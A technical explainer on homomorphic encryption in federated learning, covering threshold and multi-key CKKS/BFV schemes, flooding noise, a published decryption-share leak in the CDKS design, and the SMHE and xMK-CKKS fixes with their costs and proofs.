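# Leakage from decryption shares when several organisations train a model under encryption

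## How several organisations train one model with shared decryption

In federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model while each keeps its data on its own premises. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model's weights to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. Hospitals and financial institutions are the standard examples, since they often hold similar records that they cannot give to one another.

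The change to the weights, called an update, can reveal information about the records used to compute it. For this reason, the UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends combining federated learning with homomorphic encryption, according to *PoCoFL* (2026), which describes a framework for policy-compliant training. Homomorphic encryption lets others compute on data without decrypting it, so a server can add up updates it cannot read.

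Someone must decrypt the sum of the organisations' updates, but a key that can do this can often decrypt a single update too. Several designs therefore divide the power to decrypt among the organisations. Each organisation uses its own secret key and the combined ciphertext to compute a decryption share, and recovering the result requires all the shares. Because each share depends on a secret key and is visible to other parties, privacy depends on the shares revealing nothing beyond the result.

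### One round of training

In this example, three hospitals, A, B and C, train a model using a server that holds no decryption key. The hospitals are the participants, which many papers call "clients". All three start from the same model, and each round runs as follows.

1. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
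2. Each hospital encrypts its update and sends the ciphertext to the server. At this stage, before anyone has computed on it, it is a fresh ciphertext.
3. The server adds the three ciphertexts and obtains an encryption of the sum.
4. Each hospital applies its secret key to the combined ciphertext and sends out a decryption share.
5. One of the parties adds the three shares to the combined ciphertext and reads the sum. Division by three gives the average change, which every hospital applies to its copy of the model before the next round.

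Suppose that for one model weight, A's update is −0.02, B's is 0.05 and C's is 0.03. The round should reveal only their sum, 0.06, and therefore their average, 0.02. Averaging updates this way is called federated averaging. Many systems give each organisation's update a publicly known weight in the average, which changes little in the cryptography.

The server does not need to learn the sum. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, point out that the participants need it, while the server only coordinates. But if the server can read the channel that carries the shares, it can do the final addition itself and learn the sum.

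*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) contains a small working example of the same pattern. Three sites fit a survival model to lymphoma data under one joint public key, and the server combines a partial decryption from each site. Every coefficient was within 1.73 × 10^−12 of its value when computed without encryption. This result concerns accuracy and gives no evidence about what the partial decryptions leak.

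### What a ciphertext contains

The two encryption schemes that matter most here are CKKS, which works on approximate real numbers, and BFV, which works on exact integers. The security of both rests on lattice problems. In both, a ciphertext is a pair (c0, c1) of polynomials whose coefficients are integers modulo a large number q. A typical polynomial has 8,192 coefficients. If ciphertexts only need to be added, each coefficient can carry one weight, so an update of 2^20 (about a million) weights fills 128 ciphertexts.

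The secret key s is also a polynomial, with small coefficients such as −1, 0 and 1. To encrypt a message m, a participant multiplies it by a scale factor Δ, adds small random errors and hides the result under the public key. Decryption starts with one multiplication and one addition:

c0 + c1·s = Δm + e_ct (modulo q)

The term e_ct is the ciphertext error. BFV removes it by rounding, which gives exactly m as long as the error stays below a limit set by q. CKKS divides by Δ and leaves the remaining error in the result as a small inaccuracy.

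Without the errors, anyone who saw a random polynomial a together with a·s could find s by solving linear equations. With a small, unknown error e added to a·s, they face the ring-learning-with-errors problem instead. The security of both schemes rests on the assumption that nobody can tell a pair (a, a·s + e) from two random polynomials in reasonable time.

For a fresh ciphertext under a public key, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues write the error out as

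e_ct = e_pk·u + e0 + e1·s

where e_pk is the error inside the public key, and u, e0 and e1 are random values that the encrypting participant picks. The secret key appears in the last term. An outsider who could read off e_ct for known ciphertexts would therefore be reading information about s. When the server adds ciphertexts, it adds their first halves, their second halves and, without seeing them, their errors.

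### Who holds the key, and who must not collude

The simplest arrangement gives every participant the same secret key. The server, which has no key, receives each participant's encrypted update and combines them, and participants should see only the combined ciphertext. As Morona-Mínguez and colleagues explain, privacy then depends on the server not colluding with any participant, because one leaked key is enough to decrypt every update. Each participant also needs a private channel to the server, or another participant could intercept an encrypted update and decrypt it. Participants who collude only with each other learn no more than they can work out from the sum and their own updates.

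A threshold scheme has one public key, and nobody holds the whole matching secret key. In *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE*, Asharov, Jain and colleagues (2012) built such a scheme using the fact that lattice encryption keys can be added together. Each participant draws its own key share s_i and publishes a public key for it, using a random value common to all participants. The sum of these public keys is a public key for the secret key s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3, but nobody ever computes s itself. In *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to BFV and implemented versions for BFV and CKKS in the open-source library Lattigo.

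With a key of this kind, the server and two of the three hospitals still lack the third key share even if they pool everything they have. The design aims to withstand collusion by the server and all participants but one. However, A and B can subtract their own updates from the sum to get C's update, so with only three participants, two colluders are enough. No encryption scheme prevents this, because the attack uses only the colluders' own updates and the permitted output.

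Some threshold schemes ask for fewer shares. Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux (2022), in *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, relaxed the 2021 scheme so that any t of the N participants can decrypt. Training can then continue when somebody drops out, but t colluders now suffice to open everything that they can intercept. In *PoCoFL* the key shares lie with three aggregating servers instead of the participants, and the assumption moves with them: the three servers must not all collude. Its prototype also relies on a trusted dealer to hand out the shares. (It uses ElGamal encryption, which is not a lattice scheme and has no ciphertext error to hide.)

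In a multi-key scheme, each participant generates its own key pair and encrypts under its own public key, so there is no joint key to set up. The server expands the ciphertexts into a common format before adding them. Decrypting the result requires the secret key of every participant whose ciphertext went into it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, consider multi-key schemes more flexible because a new participant can join halfway through a computation, whereas a threshold scheme in its usual form fixes the list of participants at setup. However, in the comparison by Mouchet and colleagues, the size of a multi-key BFV ciphertext grows in proportion to the number of participants and multiplication time grows with the square of that number, while neither depends on it in their threshold scheme.

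A multi-key scheme should meet the same collusion rule as a threshold scheme that needs every participant to decrypt. If the server colludes with all participants but one, they should learn nothing about the remaining participant's update beyond what the sum and their own updates imply. In a multi-key scheme, however, each fresh ciphertext is encrypted under only one participant's key. Whether the scheme meets the rule depends heavily on how the server merges ciphertexts encrypted under different keys.

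### Why a decryption share carries noise

Let (c0, c1) be the combined ciphertext in a threshold scheme. Participant i computes the share

h_i = c1·s_i + e_i

where e_i is random noise that it draws for this decryption. Adding the three shares to c0 gives

c0 + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 = Δm + e_ct + (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)

because the key shares add up to s. The last step is the same as before: rounding in BFV, division by Δ in CKKS.

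The noise protects two secrets, the first of which is the key share s_i. Without e_i, participant i would publish c1·s_i. Anyone who sees the combined ciphertext knows c1, so they could find s_i with ordinary algebra, because the decryption share would give as many linear equations as unknowns. Adding a small e_i makes finding s_i a ring-learning-with-errors problem again. For a decryption share considered by itself, noise about as small as the errors used in encryption is enough to protect s_i.

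The added noise must also hide a second secret, the ciphertext error e_ct, and this takes far more noise. Whoever adds up the shares holds the value before rounding. In BFV, that party can round it to get the exact m, then subtract Δm from the unrounded value to get e_ct + e_1 + e_2 + e_3. In CKKS, the same subtraction requires some outside knowledge of the exact sum, which a cautious analysis assumes the observer may have. If the added noise is small, the result is a good estimate of e_ct, which depends on the secret key. *Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption from LWE* (Boudgoust, 2024) concludes that if the shares have no added noise, an observer can recover the key after enough decryptions. Training produces many decryptions under one key, because a key usually stays in use for many rounds and each round decrypts many ciphertexts.

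The combined noise therefore has to be large enough to hide the ciphertext error. Such noise is called flooding noise or smudging noise. Colluding participants can subtract the noise they added themselves. If A and B collude, only e_3 hides the error from them, so each participant's noise has to be large enough to hide the error by itself.

### The flooding lemma

Asharov and colleagues credit the idea of adding extra noise at decryption to earlier work by Bendlin and Damgård, and use a short lemma to determine how much noise is enough. Suppose e is a fixed integer with absolute value at most B1, and the noise is uniform on the integers from −B2 to B2. If B1/B2 is negligible, the noise plus e is statistically indistinguishable from the noise alone.

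For example, suppose the ciphertext error in one coefficient is at most 2^10, about a thousand, and the noise is uniform between −2^50 and 2^50, a range of 2^51 + 1 integers. Adding the error shifts this range by at most 2^10. The old and new ranges overlap except for a thin strip at each end, and a value in the overlap is equally likely with or without the error. An observer learns something only when the value lands in a strip, which happens with probability at most 2^10/(2^51 + 1), or just under 2^−41. This probability is the statistical distance between the two distributions, and it limits the advantage of any observer, regardless of computing power.

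This bound applies to one coefficient, and the bounds for all decrypted coefficients add up. An update with 2^20 weights has 2^20 coefficients to decrypt, so the total is about 2^−21 for one round and roughly 1 in 20,000 for a hundred rounds. The size of the error matters just as much. Mouchet and colleagues give a worst-case formula for the error in a fresh threshold ciphertext, which comes to nearly 2^20 with three participants, 8,192 coefficients and the usual error distribution. The same noise then guarantees a bound of only about 2^−31 per coefficient. These figures are upper limits on leakage and do not describe an attack, but they show why some published recommendations call for wider noise than this example uses.

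Wide noise stays in the result and makes it less accurate. If three participants each add noise of up to 2^50, they can shift a CKKS result by 3 × 2^50 before the division by the scale factor Δ. To keep the answer accurate to about one part in a million, Δ has to be near 2^72 and q has to be larger still, which makes every ciphertext larger. Designers therefore have a reason to use less noise than the lemma requires.

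### Semi-honest and malicious participants

Any claim that decryption shares are safe depends on an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from every message it sees, and it may pool its observations with other parties. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending a malformed ciphertext, computing its share incorrectly, or stopping halfway.

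Most work on training across organisations assumes semi-honest behaviour. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues defend this assumption for groups such as hospitals, which know each other, can sign agreements beforehand and are legally accountable. They also note that in federated averaging, a single malicious participant can distort the average and keep the model from converging. Encryption does not prevent this. Their argument seems reasonable for a small consortium, but it is weaker for the server, which may be an outside company, and weaker still if an intruder takes over a participant's machines.

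In a threshold scheme, a malicious server could give the participants one hospital's fresh ciphertext and present it as the sum. Both are valid ciphertexts under the same key, so the participants could not tell them apart by inspection. Asharov and colleagues prevent this by requiring the server to prove that it did the computation correctly. For a plain sum, it is simpler to publish the whole transcript so that anyone can repeat the calculation, an approach Mouchet and colleagues describe in general terms.

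Asharov and colleagues also define a type of attacker between these two, which they call semi-malicious. It follows the protocol but chooses its supposedly random values to its own advantage, after seeing what the honest participants sent in that round. Flooding noise is one of these values, so such an attacker could set its own noise to zero, and the others must still be safe. The basic protocol withstands this. To extend it to fully malicious participants, Asharov and colleagues require each participant to attach a zero-knowledge proof in every round, which shows that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. The *PoCoFL* prototype includes similar proofs for its decryption shares, along with checks that each encrypted update stays within agreed bounds.

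### What a simulation proof has to cover

Cryptographers usually use a simulation proof to show that such a protocol is safe. They describe an algorithm, called the simulator, that receives only the colluding parties' own inputs and the permitted output, and must produce a fake record of the whole protocol run. If no efficient observer can tell the fake record from a real one, the real record contains nothing useful beyond those inputs and that output.

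In the security proof by Asharov and colleagues, the simulator relies on flooding noise. Suppose A and B collude and C is honest. The simulator does not know C's update, so it encrypts zeros in C's name. The combined ciphertext therefore contains the wrong sum, which an honest decryption would reveal. To hide this, the simulator works out A's and B's shares, at least approximately, and picks C's share so that the total comes to the correct sum plus flooding noise. In a real run, the total also contains the ciphertext error, which is missing from the simulated total. By the flooding lemma, nobody can notice the difference if the noise is wide enough. Without such wide noise, this step of the proof fails and the security guarantee is lost, although that alone would not prove the protocol insecure.

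In the definition that Wu and colleagues use, the record contains the public keys, every participant's fresh ciphertext, the ciphertexts after expansion, the combined ciphertext, all the decryption shares and, if the observer receives it, the final output. The simulator has to produce all of these together and make them consistent with each other, so showing that each item looks random on its own is not enough.

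Mouchet and colleagues address this problem in their proof. A single share looks random under the ring-learning-with-errors assumption, which would be enough if an observer saw only the shares. But A and B also see the output, and they can subtract the sum and their own noise from it to get e_ct + e_3. If they knew e_ct exactly, they could recover e_3 and reduce C's share to a set of equations without noise. C's noise hides the ciphertext error, but part of that error must also stay unknown to A and B so that they can't determine C's noise. The proof, which the paper gives as a sketch, makes this an explicit condition. Federated averaging meets it when every participant contributes a fresh ciphertext to the sum, because each ciphertext adds errors that only its sender knows.

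The fresh ciphertexts belong in the record for a similar reason. The server received them at the start of the round and still has them when the shares arrive. It may learn a great deal by analysing a share together with the fresh ciphertext that the same participant sent earlier, even if it would learn nothing from the share and the combined ciphertext alone.

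## Multi-key CKKS and BFV in federated averaging: when one share reveals one participant's update

In one family of multi-key schemes, a server can read a participant's update by adding their decryption share to one half of their fresh ciphertext. Chen, Dai and colleagues introduced the family in 2019 in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, which presents multi-key versions of BFV and CKKS. Several earlier multi-key schemes could encrypt only one bit per ciphertext, which is impractical for a model with a million weights. The new versions pack thousands of values into each ciphertext, and the team implemented them with Microsoft's SEAL library.

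In *Asymptotically Faster Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from Homomorphic Gadget Decomposition*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2022) then redesigned multiplication so that the computation grows in proportion to the number of keys instead of at least with its square. The 2023 conference version reports that a CKKS multiplication with 32 keys took 1.9 seconds, compared with 23.0 seconds for the 2019 method. Wu and colleagues call both designs CDKS, after the initials of the 2019 authors. Federated averaging doesn't benefit from faster multiplication because it only needs to add ciphertexts, and the leak comes from the way CDKS adds them.

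### Padding, adding and merging

Take the three hospitals again. Each generates its own secret key, s_A, s_B or s_C, and all three use the same public random polynomial a. Hospital A's public key is b_A = −a·s_A plus a small error. To encrypt its update m_A, A draws a small random polynomial u_A and computes

c0_A = u_A·b_A + Δm_A + small error

c1_A = u_A·a + small error

This is ordinary single-key encryption. The term u_A·b_A hides the update, and A can cancel it by multiplying c1_A by s_A:

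c0_A + c1_A·s_A = Δm_A + e_ct,A (modulo q)

Here e_ct,A is the ciphertext error in A's fresh ciphertext.

The server cannot simply add the second halves of ciphertexts that belong to different keys, because no single hospital's key would then cancel the hiding terms. It gives each hospital its own slot instead, and fills the other slots with zeros:

- A's ciphertext becomes (c0_A, c1_A, 0, 0).
- B's ciphertext becomes (c0_B, 0, c1_B, 0).
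- C's ciphertext becomes (c0_C, 0, 0, c1_C).

Adding these position by position gives the combined ciphertext:

(c0_A + c0_B + c0_C, c1_A, c1_B, c1_C)

The padding requires no secret and no cooperation between hospitals. If a fourth hospital joins halfway through, the server adds another slot, so the ciphertext grows with the number of participants.

Decrypting the combined ciphertext means multiplying each slot by the matching key and adding everything up. Since nobody should hold all three keys, each hospital works on its own slot. A computes the share

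h_A = c1_A·s_A + e_A

where e_A is fresh noise, and B and C do the same with their slots. Whoever merges the shares adds them to the first position:

(c0_A + c0_B + c0_C) + h_A + h_B + h_C = Δ(m_A + m_B + m_C) + small errors

The hospitals get the correct sum.

### What one share gives away

The addition mixes the first halves of the three ciphertexts, but it leaves the second halves alone. A's slot started as c1_A, and the server added only zeros to it. A therefore computes its share from the second half of its own fresh ciphertext, while the server still has the first half. Adding the two gives

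c0_A + h_A = Δm_A + e_ct,A + e_A ≈ Δm_A (modulo q)

which is A's update with a small error. Wu and colleagues reported this in June 2025 for both CKKS and BFV. The same holds for B and C, and for every ciphertext in a long update. The server learns the updates without needing anyone's secret key.

A threshold scheme does not have this weakness. A encrypts under a joint public key, so the term that hides its update depends on s_A, s_B and s_C together. A's share is also computed from the combined ciphertext, whose second half is the sum of all the participants' second halves. If the server adds that share to c0_A, it gets the update plus large random-looking terms that it cannot remove. In CDKS, the hiding term depends only on s_A, and A's share is enough to cancel it.

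The leak is hard to separate from the reason the scheme works. Wu and colleagues explain that merging gives the right answer because each participant's share decrypts that participant's own ciphertext. The joint decryption is the sum of three separate decryptions, so anyone who has one participant's ciphertext and share can recover that participant's update without computing the sum.

Ma, Naas and colleagues had already written down the same identity for multi-key CKKS in *Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021). They concluded that the scheme was "not directly applicable to federated learning" because the server could decrypt individual updates. The 2025 analysis also covers BFV and the faster 2023 design, and names affected applications.

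Both groups show the flaw by algebra. Ma and colleagues ran federated learning with multi-key CKKS on small devices, but as a baseline for comparing energy and other resource use. The 2025 analysis includes no experiment that recovers an update or a training record. The lack of an experiment hardly weakens the finding about updates, since the equation that makes the sum correct also makes each term readable. Recovering a patient's record from an update is a further step, and whether it works depends on the model and on how the hospital trained it.

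### Who has both pieces

To use the identity against A, an observer needs c0_A, from A's fresh ciphertext, and h_A, A's individual share. In the usual setup, the server has both for every hospital by the end of the round.

A semi-honest server can recover a hospital's update after a single normal round, without altering any messages or colluding with another hospital. The hospitals would see nothing unusual, because the server does the extra addition on its own machine. Encrypting the network connections does not prevent this, since the server is the intended recipient of both the ciphertext and the decryption share.

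It is less clear whether the other hospitals can recover A's update. Wu and colleagues write that either the server or the participants can recover updates, and they call c0_A public. But in the protocol they describe, each participant sends its fresh ciphertext to the server and gets back only the combined one. If A broadcasts its share, hospital B would see the share, but it would see c0_A only as part of a sum. B can apply the identity if it also obtains A's fresh ciphertext, for example by intercepting it on an unprotected connection.

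It could also get the ciphertext from a public transcript of the round, which helps to catch a cheating server in a threshold scheme. In CDKS, a transcript containing the fresh ciphertexts and the shares would let every hospital read the others' updates.

One possible fix is for the participants to add up either the first halves or the shares among themselves, so that the server never has both pieces for one participant. Ma and colleagues considered this but rejected it because updates could still leak if participants and the server colluded. Suppose the hospitals exchange their shares without the server seeing them. If B passes the shares it received to the server, the server can read the updates of both A and C. Ma and colleagues wanted individual updates to stay private as long as at least two participants stayed out of the collusion, but here one dishonest hospital would be enough to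 expose the other two.

### Hiding an error and hiding a message

The identity still holds when the shares contain flooding noise. Each share already includes some noise, which Wu and colleagues, in their description of CDKS, make the same size as ordinary encryption errors. Chen and colleagues actually specify a wider distribution, as do Ma and colleagues, but the wider noise does not remove the identity either.

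We can see why from the earlier flooding example, where the scale factor Δ is 2^72 and each hospital adds noise of up to 2^50. Hospital A encrypts its change to one weight, −0.02, as −0.02 × 2^72. When the server computes c0_A + h_A and divides by Δ, A's noise changes the result by at most 2^−22, or about 0.00000024. The ciphertext error is far smaller, so the server recovers −0.02 correct to six decimal places.

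That noise is still wide enough to hide the ciphertext error and protect the secret key, which is its purpose according to the summary of multi-key BFV by Nakashima, Sugizaki and colleagues in *Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Threshold Re-Encryption*. But the encoded update is about 84,000 times larger than the noise, because designers choose Δ to be large enough that the noise will not disturb the message.

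In BFV, the server can even recover A's update exactly as A encoded it. Nakashima and colleagues note that joint decryption is correct as long as the total noise, including the smudging noise, stays below a threshold set by the parameters. If the parameters keep the combined noise of all three hospitals below that threshold, A's noise alone is below it too, and rounding removes all the noise from c0_A + h_A.

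The flooding lemma gives the amount of noise each hospital would have to add to hide the updates themselves. If no weight changes by more than 0.1 in a round, reducing the statistical distance for one weight to 2^−41, as in the earlier example, would require noise of up to about 110 billion, in the same units as the weight.

Even a much weaker target would require too much noise. For a distance of 1 per cent, the noise would have to range from −5 to 5. Merging adds every share, so all of this noise ends up in the result. The average of three such noise values is typically about 1.7 in size, but the average change the hospitals want to learn is 0.02, so the model would be training on noise. The 1 per cent bound also applies to only one weight in one round, so it would guarantee practically nothing across a million weights.

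Independent noise partly averages out with more participants, but the typical error in the average shrinks only with the square root of their number. Reducing it to 0.002, a tenth of the change in this example, would take about two million participants, far more than a consortium of hospitals would have.

A's noise affects A's update and the sum equally. Randomness can hide the update without distorting the sum only if something later cancels it, and independently drawn flooding noise does not cancel. SMHE, the fix that Wu and colleagues propose, uses masks that cancel.

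### What the 2019 design promised

Chen and colleagues claim that their schemes are IND-CPA secure under the ring-learning-with-errors assumption. In IND-CPA, the standard test for encryption, an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, and must be unable to tell which. Chen and colleagues argue that their schemes inherit this security from ordinary BFV and CKKS because they encrypt in exactly the same way.

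The claim can hold despite the leak because the attacker in this test never sees a decryption share. A's fresh ciphertext can be secure until A sends out h_A.

The simulation-based definition that Wu and colleagues use includes the shares, and CDKS cannot meet it. Suppose A colludes with the server while B and C are honest. A simulator given only A's update and the total can compute the sum of B's and C's updates, but not how that sum divides between them. In a real run, c0_B + h_B reveals B's update and c0_C + h_C reveals C's, so the simulator would have to fake ciphertexts and shares that match two values it cannot compute.

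Chen and colleagues do not prove that the decryption shares are safe. In their protocol, each party receives its own part of the ciphertext. They say that no party should hold several secret keys, and they offer noise flooding as "one simple solution", adding that any secure method with the same function would do. They ask for noise with a larger variance than the encryption errors, but in describing the protocol they do not say how much larger. They also leave open who merges the shares and whether that party may have seen the fresh ciphertexts, which is the decisive question for federated averaging.

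Chen and colleagues' own demonstration uses a trained model rather than federated averaging. One party encrypts an image of a handwritten digit, another encrypts a trained neural network, and a cloud server classifies the image in about 1.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues state that even a server colluding with one party could not learn the other's input, citing IND-CPA security. This justification is insufficient because the two parties also have to produce decryption shares at the end, which IND-CPA security does not cover.

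Still, the 2025 finding does not show that this application leaks. When the network multiplies ciphertexts, it combines the slots and then writes new values into them. The final slots no longer hold the second half of anyone's fresh ciphertext, so the identity does not apply in the form given above. Whether the shares are safe after such a computation needs separate analysis.

Wu and colleagues conclude that CDKS "fails to provide the level of security it claims". Ma and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion in 2021, which fits the evidence better. The encryption has the security its designers proved, but the suggested method of joint decryption is insecure when the ciphertexts have only been added and one party can see both the fresh ciphertexts and the shares. The distinction makes little practical difference to a hospital that followed the 2019 description in federated averaging, because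 the server could read its updates either way.

### Applications named as affected

Wu and colleagues judge that two applications of multi-key CKKS do not meet their stated security goals. One is a system for privacy-preserving federated learning. The other lets several data owners jointly fit a sparse Gaussian process, a statistical model that summarises a large dataset by a small number of points and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

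A system that uses one of these schemes does not necessarily have the same leak. Nakashima and colleagues, for instance, build on the 2019 version of BFV but replace the participants' joint decryption with several proxy servers, which convert the encrypted result into a form that one chosen recipient can decrypt. The published identity concerns shares that participants compute from their own slots, so it does not show whether this kind of design is safe.

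## SMHE and xMK-CKKS: combining ciphertexts before anyone decrypts

In CDKS, each hospital's decryption share exposes its update because the hospital applies its key to half of its own fresh ciphertext. Two published fixes combine the hospitals' ciphertexts before anyone decrypts. In SMHE (Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption), proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2025, the hospitals keep separate keys, and the server adds random masks to each hospital's slot. In xMK-CKKS, proposed by Ma and colleagues in 2021, the hospitals encrypt under the sum of their public keys, and each computes its share from the sum of all the ciphertexts. xMK-CKKS is simpler and sends less data, but SMHE works better when the group's members change.

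### How the masks cancel

Start with only hospitals A and B. As before, each has a secret key s and a public key b ≈ −a·s, and both use the same public polynomial a. Along with its encrypted update, A sends the server two extra items, both made from a small random polynomial r_A that A keeps secret:

- an encryption of zero, (z0_A, z1_A), with z0_A = r_A·b_A + small error and z1_A = r_A·a + small error
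- an encryption of r_A itself under A's key, called Γ_A

A can prepare both without knowing who else will take part. The server brings in B's public key later, when it multiplies Γ_A by the difference b_B − b_A. This gives a pair (x0_A, x1_A) that decrypts under A's key to

x0_A + x1_A·s_A ≈ r_A·(b_B − b_A) (modulo q)

A's encryption of zero decrypts to roughly zero under A's key, but not under B's. Because a·s_B ≈ −b_B, B's key gives

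z0_A + z1_A·s_B ≈ r_A·(b_A − b_B) (modulo q)

The two results are equal and opposite, so

(x0_A + x1_A·s_A) + (z0_A + z1_A·s_B) ≈ 0 (modulo q)

The server uses this by putting x1_A in A's slot and z1_A in B's slot. It does the same in the other direction with the items B sent. A's slot, which held only c1_A in CDKS, now holds

c1_A + x1_A + z1_B

and B's slot holds c1_B + x1_B + z1_A. The matching first halves (x0_A, z0_A, x0_B and z0_B) go into the first position of the combined ciphertext, together with c0_A and c0_B.

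Suppose the server again tries to read A's update from A's share. It adds the share to c0_A and to the matching first halves, x0_A and z0_B. Instead of Δm_A, it gets Δm_A + M_AB plus a small error, where

M_AB = (r_A + r_B)·(b_B − b_A)

The same calculation for B gives Δm_B − M_AB. The server knows b_B − b_A but not r_A or r_B, so it cannot simply subtract the mask. When it adds the results for A and B, M_AB cancels and Δ(m_A + m_B) remains.

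With more participants, the server arranges them in a ring and masks each slot with items from the two neighbours. In a ring of three, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. If M_AC and M_BC are the masks for the other two pairs, the three shares open to

- Δm_A + M_AB + M_AC for A
- Δm_B − M_AB + M_BC for B
- Δm_C − M_AC − M_BC for C

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. They can therefore be as large as the modulus q, whereas flooding noise of that size would destroy the sum. The masks are not perfectly random, because each is a small secret polynomial multiplied by a public one. They can hide an update only if the ring-learning-with-errors problem is hard, which the encryption itself also assumes.

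### Keeping the error small

Like any lattice ciphertext, Γ_A contains a small error, and multiplying Γ_A by b_B − b_A multiplies the error as well as r_A. Since b_B − b_A looks like a random polynomial with coefficients of any size up to q, the enlarged error would swamp the result and the masks would no longer cancel.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with gadget decomposition, which splits a large multiplier into small pieces. Decimal digits show the principle. Suppose the server has to multiply an encrypted number r by 4,725. If it has one encryption of r with error e, the error grows to 4,725e. If A instead supplies encryptions of r, 10r, 100r and 1,000r, each with an error of at most e, the server can multiply them by the digits 5, 2, 7 and 4 and add the results. The total is still 4,725r, but the error is at most 18e.

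Γ_A works the same way. It consists of several encryptions of r_A, each scaled by a different public constant, and the server splits b_B − b_A into the same number of polynomials with small coefficients. The tests used eight pieces. The error from this step is at most

τ·N·B·B_H

where τ is the number of pieces, N the number of coefficients in a polynomial, B a bound on the encryption errors and B_H the largest coefficient in any piece. In return for the smaller error, participants have to send more data, because each Γ contains τ ciphertexts instead of one.

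### Masks in earlier multi-key schemes

Wu and colleagues adapted the idea from a multi-key scheme that Clear and McGoldrick published in 2015 and Mukherjee and Wichs simplified in 2016. Both versions build on GSW, an encryption scheme whose ciphertexts are matrices. As in Wu and colleagues' scheme, a participant publishes encrypted randomness along with its ciphertext. Whoever does the computation later combines the encrypted randomness with another participant's public key to build a mask.

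The GSW schemes need the masks to get the right answer. Applying B's key to A's ciphertext leaves an unwanted term, (b_A − b_B) times A's randomness, which the mask removes. The ciphertext then behaves as if A had encrypted the message under both keys, so the server can multiply it as well as add it. CDKS already gives correct sums by padding with zeros, so SMHE needs the masks only for privacy.

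GSW masks could not be used directly because CKKS and BFV ciphertexts are pairs of polynomials. The GSW schemes also encrypt one bit at a time, and each expanded ciphertext grows with the square of the number of participants, whereas in SMHE it grows linearly. For a network with 109,386 weights, Wu and colleagues put the traffic of the 2016 scheme at 33.39 GB per round, compared with 16 MB for SMHE.

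### What the masks cost

Wu and colleagues tested SMHE with CKKS on two image-recognition tasks. The smaller model was a fully connected network with 109,386 weights, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The larger was a light version of AlexNet, an image classifier, with 1.25 million weights, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The comparison included CDKS and xMK-CKKS.

| Scheme | Small network, traffic per round | AlexNet, traffic per round | AlexNet, estimated training time | AlexNet, final accuracy |
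|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDKS | 7 MB | 76.5 MB | 180 hours | 73.97% |
| xMK-CKKS | 7 MB | 76.5 MB | 194 hours | 73.79% |
| SMHE | 16 MB | 139.5 MB | 232 hours | 73.84% |

The training times are estimates for ten participants. Wu and colleagues simulated the training on one computer until the model stopped improving, then calculated the total time from the bandwidth and the number of rounds. Without encryption, the AlexNet would take 4.2 hours to train and reach 74.01 per cent accuracy. CDKS encryption raises the training time to 180 hours. The masks add another 52 hours and hardly affect accuracy.

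The times are long partly because the participants exchange updates after every mini-batch, a small group of training examples, which means about 10,000 rounds for the AlexNet. With federated averaging, participants often train for much longer between exchanges, so the masks would add fewer hours.

Wu and colleagues state that SMHE increases running time and traffic by "less than 2×" compared with CDKS. The AlexNet results fit this, with 1.8 times the traffic and 1.3 times the training time, but the small network's results exceed it. Its traffic per round is 2.3 times as high, and the server's computing time is 2.2 times as long (2.17 seconds against 0.97). Their estimate of total traffic for training the small network, 41.4 GB against 23.8 GB, is below 2×, but it is inconsistent with their per-round figures, which imply that SMHE's total should be about 2.2 times that of CDKS.

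The comparison with xMK-CKKS also needs care, because its reported time per round seems to include key creation. Creating the keys for the small network took 0.08 seconds with SMHE and 5.09 seconds with xMK-CKKS, where the participants have to build a joint key. For one AlexNet round, the reported time on the participants' side is 2.72 seconds for CDKS, 4.64 for SMHE and 7.77 for xMK-CKKS. The gap between CDKS and xMK-CKKS is about five seconds, close to the time xMK-CKKS took to create keys for the small network.

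In Ma and colleagues' protocol, however, the participants create their keys once, before training starts. Five extra seconds in each of 10,000 rounds would add up to about 14 hours, the whole difference between CDKS and xMK-CKKS in the table. With a fixed group of participants, xMK-CKKS probably takes about as long as CDKS, so SMHE's extra traffic provides flexibility that such a group may not need.

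### What the SMHE proof covers

One of the two parts of the security argument for SMHE covers what a participant sends before decryption: its encrypted update, its encryption of zero, and Γ. Wu and colleagues first replace the content of Γ with zero, a change nobody can detect without the secret key. No message then contains an encryption of r, so they can replace the other two items with encryptions of random values. The resulting messages do not depend on the update.

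The other part is a simulation proof that includes the decryption shares. The adversary is semi-honest and sees every message but holds no participant's secret key. The proof therefore covers an eavesdropper who records all the traffic and a server acting alone, which is the case where CDKS fails.

The published proof for SMHE does not address a server that colludes with a hospital. A colluding hospital would contribute its secret key, its update and its own r, but the simulator in the proof receives only the public parameters and the final result. Wu and colleagues do not state how many colluding participants SMHE can withstand. Schemes of this kind usually aim to protect each participant even if the server and all the other participants collude, and the proof does not establish this. The proof also does not cover malicious parties, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs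 in future work to handle them.

The noise in the shares is also very small. Wu and colleagues draw it from the same distribution as the secret keys. In their tests, that distribution gives coefficients of 0 or 1, while the encryption errors have a standard deviation of 3.2. SMHE omits the flooding noise that Mukherjee and Wichs included in their 2016 scheme.

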